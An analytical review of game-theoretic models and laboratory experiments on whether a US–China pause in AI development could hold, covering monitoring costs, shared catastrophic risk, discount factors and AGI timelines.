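In the scenario behind Gan's game, a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time. The chances in the game itself are much lower. At the start, the greater danger in the scenario undermines an agreement. If the follower cheats, the leader can either stay paused and accept second place or restart and enter a race that will probably kill everyone. The follower knows the leader would rather stay paused, so the threat to restart does not deter it, and no amount of monitoring helps. The two countries are now playing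 Chicken, like the drivers in Oye's example.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4. For the first six months, the two countries would have to rely on trust or some other threat.

A lower risk of catastrophe does not solve the problem either. If a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from restraint that they are barely willing to pay for inspectors. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

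### What the dates depend on

Gan calls these numbers illustrative, and month 18.9 is not a forecast. No evidence supports the values the model assumes the two governments place on survival and control, or the monitoring cost of 27. The general result is firmer because it holds for any fixed monitoring cost and any fixed gain from cooperation. As long as the follower's research capacity grows during the pause while the gap stays fixed, its catch-up time falls towards zero, and the agreement must eventually stop being worthwhile.

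The model's definition of a successful breakout is more doubtful. It counts a follower as having won once it passes the point where the leader paused. Yet when Gan let the follower cheat from the first day and kept the leader paused for the full 36 months, the leader still reached the final milestone first after restarting, because its research was much faster. The time a breakout takes matters only if a country can do something important with a temporary lead, and Fearon disagreed with Hendrycks and colleagues about whether it can.

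Gan also derives only the follower's window from the physical model and assumes 12 months for the leader's. If the leader's window shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of progress at full speed would give the leader a decisive advantage, the agreement ends at month 12.4. Since the United States would start with more compute and better models, the leader's window is the one that would worry Beijing.

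For a study of the shadow of the future, Gan's largest omission is repeated reviews. Gan solves a single review, in which the governments decide once whether to comply and the only punishment is to restart the race. Repeated renewal could make cooperation easier, as Gan notes, because each side would have later rounds of restraint to lose. But it could also bring back unravelling. The value of 2.5 for mutual restraint assumes the pause runs to its end. If both governments expected the review at month 24 to fail, restraint at month 18 would be worth less than that, and the failure could spread backwards to earlier reviews.

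### Whether Plan A could outlast the clock

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. This comparison is too harsh because Gan assumes compute grows fourfold a year. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the plan's own figures for 2034 to 2040 are much lower, roughly 1.3 to 2 times a year. If compute doubled every 18 months, near the middle of that range, a simplified version of Gan's catch-up calculation would have the agreement last about 46 months. That is still short of 60, but somewhat cheaper monitoring or matched safety research could cover the difference.

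Forethought, a research organisation, is nonetheless worried about the same stockpile. Plan A would hold back AI software from about 2030 while compute grew roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. On that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, leaving only hours to respond at the end of the pause. Companies would also have published algorithms that the deal forbade them to use, so a cheat could adopt all of them at once.

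Plan A aims to deter cheating by giving each country the power to destroy the other's compute. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Each side's chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could wreck the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep its own data centres and join the race. Wrecking the American ones would be certain to cause immense economic damage, and it might not help China win, since the United States could already have copied its improved models elsewhere. Gan's threat to restart the race is easier to believe, because a government that carries it out recovers something for itself.

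The plan would also let China nearly catch up in compute and would make all algorithms public. Forethought objects that this would leave China better placed to win if the deal broke down. In Gan's model, making the rivals more alike would also give them less time to respond to a breach.

Forethought leans towards the reverse, where countries stop adding chips and let software improve slowly. Holding compute constant would stop Gan's clock, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does, and Forethought thinks that better algorithms may produce systems that are harder to understand than those produced by more compute. Better algorithms would also make inspection less reliable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose to verify limits on training by tracking chips, and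 believe that their scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They warn that advances in AI could make it less effective, so they would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

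## Does the shared danger of racing make restraint easier?

Inspectors matter because a government might gain by cheating in secret. But if racing endangers everyone, a government that cheats also endangers itself, which may deter it whether or not anyone would find out.

### How the danger changes the payoffs

Suppose both states count the danger from any round in which either one races as a loss of *c*. With the usual payoffs, racing alone is then worth 5 − *c* and mutual racing 1 − *c*, while mutual restraint is still worth 3. A breach gains less, and the permanent race that follows is worse, so the critical discount factor falls from 0.5 to (2 − *c*)/4, which is 0.25 when *c* is 1. If *c* is above 2, racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, like World 2 in the RAND model. Even a government that cared nothing about later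 rounds would then keep to the limits if it expected the other to do the same.

That calculation treats the harm as immediate. Suppose instead that each round of racing has a probability *k* of causing a catastrophe that wipes out all later payoffs. For a state with a δ of 0.9, future restraint is worth 27 today, so a breach that gains 2 is not worthwhile if *k* is above 2/27, or about 7%, even if the other side never retaliates. For a state with a δ of 0.5, future restraint is worth only 3, and *k* has to be above 67%. The danger can replace retaliation as a deterrent, but it does little to restrain an impatient government unless the harm would come quickly.

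### How much danger is enough

Whether the shared danger makes restraint easier depends on how much a government would gain by winning the race, and on whether it thinks losing to its rival would be as bad as a catastrophe for everyone.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove to other countries how their owner had used them, or block forbidden uses. To see whether an agreement based on such chips would last, they give mutual compliance a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Winning a race is worth *U*. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise the first to cheat wins with probability *q*, cheating does not pay as long as

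*U*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1.

No discount factor appears because the payoffs are totals for the whole future. If *U* is 1.5 and *d* is 10%, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie expect fast detection to keep *q* near one half, because the victim could respond before the cheat had built much of a lead. If *d* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is one third in this example, even a government certain to beat its rival would comply. (The paper gives this threshold as 1/*U*, which does not follow from the inequality.)

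The result is sensitive to *U*. A value of 1.5 means governments mostly want to keep what they have. If they valued extra territory and resources in proportion to the amount, *U* would be between 2 and 10. At 2, the limit on *q* falls from 0.74 to 0.56. Treating defeat as equal to catastrophe also makes the agreement look stronger than it is, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If defeat were worth 0.5 and *U* stayed at 1.5, the limit would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

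*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race to superintelligence in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat. A safe win is worth 1, defeat in a winner-takes-all race is worth 0, and catastrophe is worth −*C*. A state that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a state that wins after pausing for safety never does. But racing makes a win more likely. With the paper's main settings, a state that races against an equal rival that has paused wins 82% of the time instead of 50%.

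The table applies their formulas to a leader and a laggard. It gives the smallest *C* at which each would pause.

| Leader's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
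| 88% | 0 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Equal rivals race if *C* is below 1.6 and pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, or if the states are twice as uncertain about what superintelligence requires, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

In this model, a bigger gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, because the leader will probably win anyway. A pause only delays the contest, and the leader keeps its advantage when the contest resumes, so China would have more reason than the United States to cheat. The earlier estimate that the United States would be more tempted to cheat applies to a permanent freeze, which would take away the prize that the leader expects to win.

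Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would raise *C*. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence doesn't show how Trump or Xi would compare a catastrophe with losing the race. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it would be safe.

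In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start by assuming, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and put survival first. If so, they argue, a rival has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that can defeat a great power could also destroy the country that built it if its makers lost control, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt.

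In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone shows restraint. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the other side complies is more than one in nine. This is why they think verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

Much depends on the value of 2 that they assume for racing alone. They also give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. It sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and considers that outcome just as bad, so it races. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, which is a much stricter standard than one in nine. The danger of a coup may not deter governments much either, since the leaders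 making the decision might expect to gain power themselves.

### How far a dangerous race goes

These models treat racing as a single choice. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how far two competing firms will develop a dangerous technology before they stop. A firm that stops can never restart. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. Development by the more advanced firm may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. Once both have stopped, the danger disappears and the profits continue.

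If a firm continues after its rival has stopped, its progress raises all its future profits at a rate α, but it risks losing them in a disaster with hazard rate λ. It should therefore continue only while α exceeds λ. If α is 0.5 a year and the hazard is rising, the firm stops when the hazard rate reaches 0.5 a year, which means a 39% chance of disaster within a year.

If the firms can see each other perfectly, neither goes beyond that point. If one stops there, the other sees this, has no further reason to continue, and stops too, so the first can stop without fear of being left behind. But the limit is not especially safe. If a rival's progress lowers a firm's profits at a rate β of 0.25, the two would do best to stop together when the hazard is α − β, or 0.25, which means a 22% annual chance of disaster. When they compete, they continue until the annual chance is 39%.

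Now suppose a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until the news arrives, the firm that stopped falls further behind and remains exposed to the danger from its rival's work. If the news is too slow to arrive, stopping first is not worth it. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, although both firms know it will end in disaster. Stopping together is also an equilibrium, but neither firm can bring it about by stopping alone.

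For a constant hazard above α and a discount rate *r*, Fudenberg and Koh show that news must arrive at a rate of at least

*r*α/(λ − α + β)

to rule out endless racing. The average delay can therefore be at most (λ − α + β)/(*r*α). Their figures use *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. If these are annual rates, the limit is 15 years. Raising *r* to 0.5 cuts it to three years, because the firm that stops suffers first and enjoys the safe profits later. Raising α to 0.9 cuts it to just under four years, because stopping means giving up more growth. Lowering the hazard to 0.6 cuts it to seven years, because an endless race is then less ruinous. So the shared danger makes slow monitoring more tolerable, but patience still matters.

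When news travels faster than the threshold in this example, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping. Each would still prefer to stop second, because it would gain a little progress before hearing that the other has stopped. But faster news shrinks that gain, and both lose by waiting, so with very fast news they do not wait long.

### Trust and transparency

Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

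- If each firm thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is willing to stop, every equilibrium is an endless race.
- Between 9% and 17%, both firms might stop at once or both might race forever. Neither will stop first, but each will stop if it expects the other to stop at the same moment.
- Above 17%, stopping first can be worthwhile. An endless race between two willing firms is still possible but becomes unlikely as trust grows. If each puts the chance at 50%, the probability of such a race is at most about 4%.

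These percentages are low because safety is worth so much more than an endless race in this example.

Faster news does not always make restraint easier. A firm that plans to stop at the same time as its rival may be tempted to wait for proof that the rival has stopped, and faster news shortens that wait. If each firm gives the other an 8% chance of being willing to stop, they can stop together in equilibrium when the average delay in the news is more than about two and a half years. With shorter delays, the temptation to wait is too strong for stopping together to be an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay is below about six months. Between six months and two and a half years, the firms race forever in every equilibrium.

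Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that openness can also be harmful when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Public knowledge of each side's capabilities usually makes a race safer, but in this case rivals who discover that they are close may cut safety drastically to win.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that their model may also apply to the United States and China. But profits in the model change gradually with the gap between the firms, so neither firm can gain a decisive advantage. The model also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If existing systems remained dangerous, the firms' restraint would depend on how fast the hazard was growing. With *r* at 0.1 and a hazard that rises by 0.05 a year, firms stop once α is below 0.25 if the hazard is already 0.1, but continue until α is below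 0.05 if it is already 0.9. More danger can therefore prolong the race, because people who expect a disaster anyway have little left to protect.

### Pauses that can be reversed

Governments can restart a programme, just as firms in a second model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, and a disaster is possible only when the leading technology gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing together at the speed of safety research.

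If the hazard of racing is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), both firms are better off racing, and pacing cannot last. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because a leading firm would slow down even if its rival kept racing. Between these cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, each firm can deter the other by threatening to race forever after a breach, as in grim trigger. Above the upper cutoff, neither firm would believe that threat, but pacing continues without it because firms that fear a disaster so much have little reason to speed up.

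Greater danger also gives firms or inspectors more time to discover a breach. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals learn about a firm's new models only when it releases them. With a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.09 units of time if the hazard is 0.6, and up to 0.61 if it is 0.9. If the unit is a year, those limits are about one month and seven months. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. A discount rate of 3 a year implies extreme impatience, so these lengths are only illustrative.

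### Would a government carry out a threat to race?

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends only on the leading technology. But a second racer may add to it, for instance by leaving neither side time for caution. Suppose that each state loses 1 if one of them races and 3 if both do. Racing alone is then worth 4, mutual restraint 3, being restrained alone −1 and mutual racing −2. These payoffs make the game Chicken, because a state whose rival races gets −1 by staying restrained and −2 by racing too. The victim of a breach would therefore rather not retaliate, and the cheat knows this. The formula for grim trigger assumes that the victim does retaliate, so its critical discount factor of only 0.17 doesn't show that almost any government would comply.

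For the same reason, the agreement in Gan's most dangerous scenario could not start straight away. If the danger ends once the first country safely completes its transition to superintelligence, a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 29% chance of catastrophe, only slightly more than the 27% for a mutual pause. In a similar case, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader pauses even though it knows that the laggard will race. This happens in the last row of their table if *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6.

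It might be more believable for the punishment to require the cheat to stop while the victim races alone. In the Chicken example, neither side would want to deviate if both expected this, since the victim gets 4 by racing rather than 3 by stopping, and the cheat gets −1 by stopping rather than −2 by racing. If the punishment were permanent, restraint would need a δ of only 0.2. But a government that had just broken an agreement might expect the other side to back down instead, and both could end up racing.

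*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a bleaker conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to race. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first if no catastrophe follows, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe that costs each country 1,000. Deploying first is worth −460 on average, and letting the rival deploy is worth −500. Both countries would therefore rush to deploy, although each expects to lose heavily. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, deploying first would still be better by the same 40.

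The danger cancels out because, in the model, if one country waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth 0, and both would wait. An agreement can therefore make the danger a reason to wait, but only if each government believes the other will keep to it.

### When the governments disagree about the danger

Estimates of the danger vary widely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mainly uses a 75% chance that full-speed development would end in catastrophe, following the AI Futures Project. It also tests 25%, based on a group of forecasters, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, although these do not assume a full-speed race. A common speed rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points under the 75% estimate and by 21 points under the 25% estimate. Two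 governments that believed different estimates could therefore expect very different benefits from the same agreement.

Inspections would have to be strict enough to deter the less worried government. In Aarne and Petrie's inequality with *U* at 1.5, a government that sees a 30% chance of catastrophe complies unless cheating gives it at least a 95% chance of winning. A government that sees a 5% chance of catastrophe cheats once its chance of winning by doing so reaches about 70%. The more worried government would also be more reluctant to answer a breach by racing. If its rival knew this, the agreement could be weaker than if neither government had believed in the danger.

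Each government may also trust its own safety work more than the other's. In the example from *Strategic Preemption*, the advantage of deploying first rises from 40 to 150 if a country thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. Most of the increase comes from the country's wish to prevent a catastrophe caused by its rival's system, and this motive grows with the size of the possible catastrophe. Both countries can have this motive at once, even though at most one of them can be right that its own system is safer.

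Even governments that agreed on the odds of losing control of AI might take the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable. Governments might also not know at what point development becomes dangerous, and models of climate thresholds suggest that such uncertainty can weaken cooperation.

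Evidence might bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found that public debaters who disagree about extinction from AI mostly disagree about how the technology will develop and what it will cause, rather than about which outcomes would be good. Governments may be different, since they also have strategic reasons to play down a danger. A serious accident could raise both governments' estimates at once. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that even this would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That prediction again assumes that each country expects the other to go ahead.

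## How do people behave in repeated games and experimental races?

In the models so far, players work out which strategy is best for them and then follow it. Economists have tested whether people behave this way by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against the same anonymous partner. After each round, a die roll or a computer's random draw determines whether the game continues. The chance of another round plays the role of the discount factor, δ.

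### Does a longer shadow raise cooperation?

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, recruited 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die decided whether a game continued after each round, and the chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. In the other half, students knew they would play exactly one, two or four rounds. The games with a die had the same average lengths, so the comparison separates the effect of leaving the end of the game open from the effect of playing more rounds.

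Once the students had some practice, they cooperated 9% of the time when there was no chance of another round, 27% when the chance was one half and 38% when it was three quarters. They also cooperated more when the game ended at random than when its length was fixed. In games that averaged four rounds, 46% cooperated in the first round if the end was random and 35% if it was fixed. By the fourth round, these rates had fallen to 35% and 11%.

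Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. The critical discount factor, δ*, was 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so when the chance of another round was one half, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium only with the second set. Both players cooperated in 3% of rounds with the first set and in only 19% with the second. The students responded to the threshold even though nobody had pointed it out to them.

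People respond more to the chance of future rounds as they gain experience with the game. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 15 papers with 2,415 participants and estimated how much cooperation in the opening round increases when the chance of another round rises from about 10% to about 90%. The increase is only 14 percentage points in the first game people play, but 39 points by the seventh and 61 by the fifteenth. Beginners cooperate about half the time even when the game will probably end after one round. With experience, they learn to stop cooperating in those games and to cooperate more in games that will probably continue.

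### Why passing the threshold is not enough

For *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette had 266 students at New York University each play between 23 and 77 games, randomly paired anew for each one. When one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector got 50 points and the cooperator got 12. Mutual defection gave each player 25 points, and mutual cooperation gave each 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session.

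In the sessions where mutual cooperation paid 32 and the chance of another round was 0.75, δ* is 0.72, so cooperation is only just an equilibrium. Against a partner who follows grim trigger, cooperating is worth 32/0.25 = 128 and defecting is worth 50 + 0.75 × 25/0.25 = 125, so cooperating gains 3. Against a partner who always defects, a player who follows grim trigger gets 12 instead of 25 in the first round and then defects too, so trying to cooperate loses 13. If *p* is the probability that the partner follows grim trigger, cooperating is worthwhile only if 3*p* is at least 13(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 13/16, or about 0.81.

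That figure is the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. It is the share of possible beliefs about the partner, from 0 to 1, for which defecting is the better choice. In general it equals

(P − S) / [(P − S) + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ) − (T − R)]

whenever δ is above δ*, and it is 1 when δ is below δ*. Andres's calculation, described earlier, fixed the belief and found how patient a player must be. This one fixes the patience and finds how much trust a player needs.

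The table shows how often students cooperated in the first round of a game, averaged over all the games they played.

| Payoff from mutual cooperation | Chance of another round | δ* | Basin of always defecting | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1 | 10% |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 61% |
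| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 85% |

Experienced players cooperated often only when δ was above δ*, but exceeding δ* was far from sufficient. The size of the margin above δ* also predicts cooperation poorly. It is 0.42 in the fourth row and 0.35 in the fifth, yet students cooperated far more in the fifth, where the basin is smaller. Even among the nine sessions where the basin was below one half, three had less cooperation in the last game than in the first.

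The pooled data look similar. By the fifteenth game, 63% of people cooperated in the first round when the basin was smaller than one half, and 20% when it was larger.

For the payoffs used in this account (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a δ of 0.75, the basin is 0.2, so a government would need to be only 20% confident in its rival. If restraint by one side alone were a disaster, with a payoff of −10 instead of 0 for that side, the government would need to be 73% confident. δ* is 0.5 in both cases. An agreement that limited how far a state could fall behind if it were cheated would therefore make restraint more likely, even if the temptation to cheat stayed the same.

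In a laboratory experiment, Andres varied the payoff to an exploited player and whether partners could message each other. People cooperated more when that payoff was higher, with or without messages. Messages also raised cooperation, apparently by making people more confident in their partners.

Players in most of these experiments see exactly what their partners did, whereas governments might not. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette describes an experiment in which the computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight, so a player who meant to cooperate sometimes appeared to cheat. Many people still cooperated, and they became more tolerant. Strategies that waited for a second or third apparent breach before punishing, or that returned to cooperation after a punishment, accounted for about 74% of play, compared with 47% when there were no errors. Grim trigger, the strategy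 behind most of the formulas above, poorly describes what people do when accidents are possible.

### When everyone knows the last round

Backward induction predicts that if both players know when the game ends, they will defect from the first round. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) re-analyses five earlier experiments with 340 participants and adds a new one. The earlier results had seemed contradictory because people defected sooner as they gained experience in some studies and later in others.

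Embrey and colleagues found that experience has two opposing effects on cooperation. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, but over time they learn to cooperate until some late round and defect from then on, which reduces early defections. Once people play this way, they gradually start defecting earlier from one game to the next, as backward induction predicts. In games of eight or ten rounds, the first effect was strong enough that cooperation in the opening round rose with experience. In games of two or four rounds, opening-round cooperation stayed low or fell.

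Cooperation can unravel very slowly. When Embrey and colleagues simulated long-run behaviour from how their participants learned, cooperation was still declining but had not disappeared where the payoffs favoured it. They found that people cooperate more in longer games mainly because cooperation is worth more in them. When they lengthened the game but adjusted the payoffs to keep the basin of always defecting the same size, first-round cooperation hardly changed.

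The speed of response also matters in experiments. When players can change their action at any moment, they cooperate no less in games with a known end than in games with a random one, probably because a partner can respond to a defection almost immediately.

This suggests that an AI agreement is less likely to collapse at once than to unravel as the two governments learn to defect early. Students discover over many games that they do better by defecting slightly before their partners, but governments may not need this trial and error because they can hire people who already know the argument.

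### When the stakes change

All these games repeat the same payoffs, and experiments that vary them are less common. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette includes one by Rojas in which two sellers faced demand that was randomly low, medium or high in each round. Sellers cooperated between 21% and 45% of the time when they learned the level of demand after choosing, and between 24% and 34% when they did not learn it at all. Neither group knew demand beforehand, so the experiment could not test Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction that people cheat more in a boom.

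In another experiment, Fréchette and Yuksel changed the payoffs partway through the session so that mutual cooperation was no longer an equilibrium, and cooperation fell quickly despite the habit of cooperating. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that years of restraint would sustain an AI agreement if the temptation to defect suddenly rose. But the experiment does not test whether people who can see the change coming would defect in advance.

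### An experimental AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them, and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round each player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

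Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, but they exposed the winner, though not the loser, to a setback that wiped out all the winner's earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The prize gives players a strong incentive to get slightly ahead. If both players are always safe in a nine-round race, each ends with 59 points. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player has a 90% chance of getting about 110 points and a 10% chance of getting nothing, even when the maximum risk is 90%.

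Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average rate of unsafe play was 56% in both conditions. The researchers had also registered a prediction that people who took bigger gambles in a separate task would be more likely to play unsafely, but they were no more likely to do so.

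The experimenters added the 10% condition after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Unsafe play was higher there, at 64%, and the difference was statistically significant in a direct comparison. But the conditions ran at different times, and about 69% of participants in the 10% condition were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition. The difference largely disappeared in an analysis that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

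The study's main findings are all exploratory, meaning that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after seeing the data:

- **The opponent's last move.** The odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This was the clearest pattern, but in a second model that gave each pair its own general level of unsafe play, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.
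- **Position in the race.** After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, although this was significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just played unsafe, the estimate ran the other way, and those who were ahead were more likely to do it again.
- **The first move.** People who started unsafe tended to play unsafe later, but the evidence for this weakened once the analysis included the other factors.

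The results therefore don't fully support the paper's title. Falling behind seems to matter mainly when both sides have been behaving safely, which is the situation an AI agreement would try to preserve. If the finding holds up, the side that is behind would be more likely to break a working agreement, and the other side would probably follow.

The experiment provides little evidence about the shadow of the future, because the chance of another round was the same in every condition. It also doesn't test a shared danger, because a reckless winner harmed nobody else. A player who fears only a private loss has less reason to want the opponent to be careful.

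### From students to governments

Some evidence suggests that the broad pattern applies beyond students. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust evidence that risk aversion, gender, altruism or training in economics affects cooperation in repeated games where cooperation is an equilibrium. Schaefer compared people with simple learning programs that played the same kind of game, and found a correlation above 0.8 between the two groups' cooperation rates. If the payoffs produce similar behaviour in such different players, the results probably do not depend on student psychology.

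The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. A longer horizon makes a big difference only after people have played several complete games, each with a fresh start. The United States and China have experience of bargaining over trade and arms, but they will not get fifteen attempts at an AI agreement. If they behaved like first-time players, even a large increase in the chance of future dealings might change their choices only modestly.

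The stakes also differ greatly. In one of Dal Bó's games, cooperating with a partner who defected cost a student 12.5 cents. A government might think the equivalent mistake in AI would endanger the country. That would greatly enlarge the basin of always defecting, so cooperation would require far more trust than the students needed.

Laboratory players also know the payoffs and the chance of another round, while governments would have to guess both. In the standard experiments, no player can win outright by defecting, because a die roll determines when the game ends and the other player can always retaliate until then. Players in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment did not have this guaranteed chance to retaliate, and a longer future made them more willing to fight.

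## Do beliefs that AGI is near shorten national horizons?

A government that thinks AGI would end the rivalry will judge the chance of another round largely by when it expects AGI to arrive. Even if it expects AGI in three years, that can be long enough for the threat of retaliation to work.

### Turning a forecast into a discount factor

Suppose that AGI ends the game and that its hazard rate is constant. If forecasters give it an even chance of arriving within *m* years, the hazard rate is ln 2/*m*. Without impatience, δ is then 2^(−Δ/*m*), where Δ is the lag in years between a breach and the response.

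| Median time to AGI | δ with a 3-month lag | δ with a 1-year lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 3 years | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| 10 years | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 25 years | 0.99 | 0.97 |

A state that expects AGI in three years and can respond to a breach within three months has about the same δ as one that expects AGI in ten years and needs a year to respond. Discounting future payoffs by 5% a year would lower the figure of 0.79 only to about 0.75.

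With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the critical discount factor δ* is 0.5, so restraint fails only if AGI will probably arrive before the other side can respond. Short timelines will therefore seldom bring δ below δ* without another problem, such as very slow detection or a much larger temptation to race. If the payoff from racing alone is 20 instead of 5, δ* rises to 0.89. Restraint then requires a median time to AGI of more than six years if the other side takes a year to respond, and about 19 months if it takes three months.

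A chance of winning outright makes short timelines much more dangerous, because the approach of AGI reduces the value of continued restraint but not the size of the prize. In the earlier example, a breach wins a fixed prize of 100 with probability *q*. With a one-year lag and a median AGI timeline of ten years, restraint survives as long as *q* is below about 0.32. With a three-year median, the limit falls to about 0.06.

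### A known date and a rising hazard

Certainty about when AGI will arrive undermines restraint more than the belief that it is near. If both governments were sure that AGI would arrive in December 2036 and end the game, backward induction would undo restraint today. If they were unsure of the date, restraint could hold even if their median estimate was three years away.

The hazard may also rise as AI improves. Suppose it starts at zero and increases steadily, at a rate that keeps the median at three years. The game then has a 93% chance of surviving the first year, which is better than under a constant hazard. But if AGI has not arrived by the fifth year, the chance of surviving that year is 50%, and the chance falls further each year after that. Two governments with a one-year lag would foresee a time when restraint was no longer in their interest, and that expectation could lead them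 to abandon the agreement earlier.

With a three-month lag, that time is 18 years away, and AGI would almost certainly arrive first. Strict backward induction would still apply, but it is hard to imagine a government cheating now because of something so improbable.

### What forecasters believed in 2026

Forecasts differed by decades. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by 2039. The institute's definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs no more than five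 times as much as human labour. A secret government system would not count, although it might matter most to a rival.

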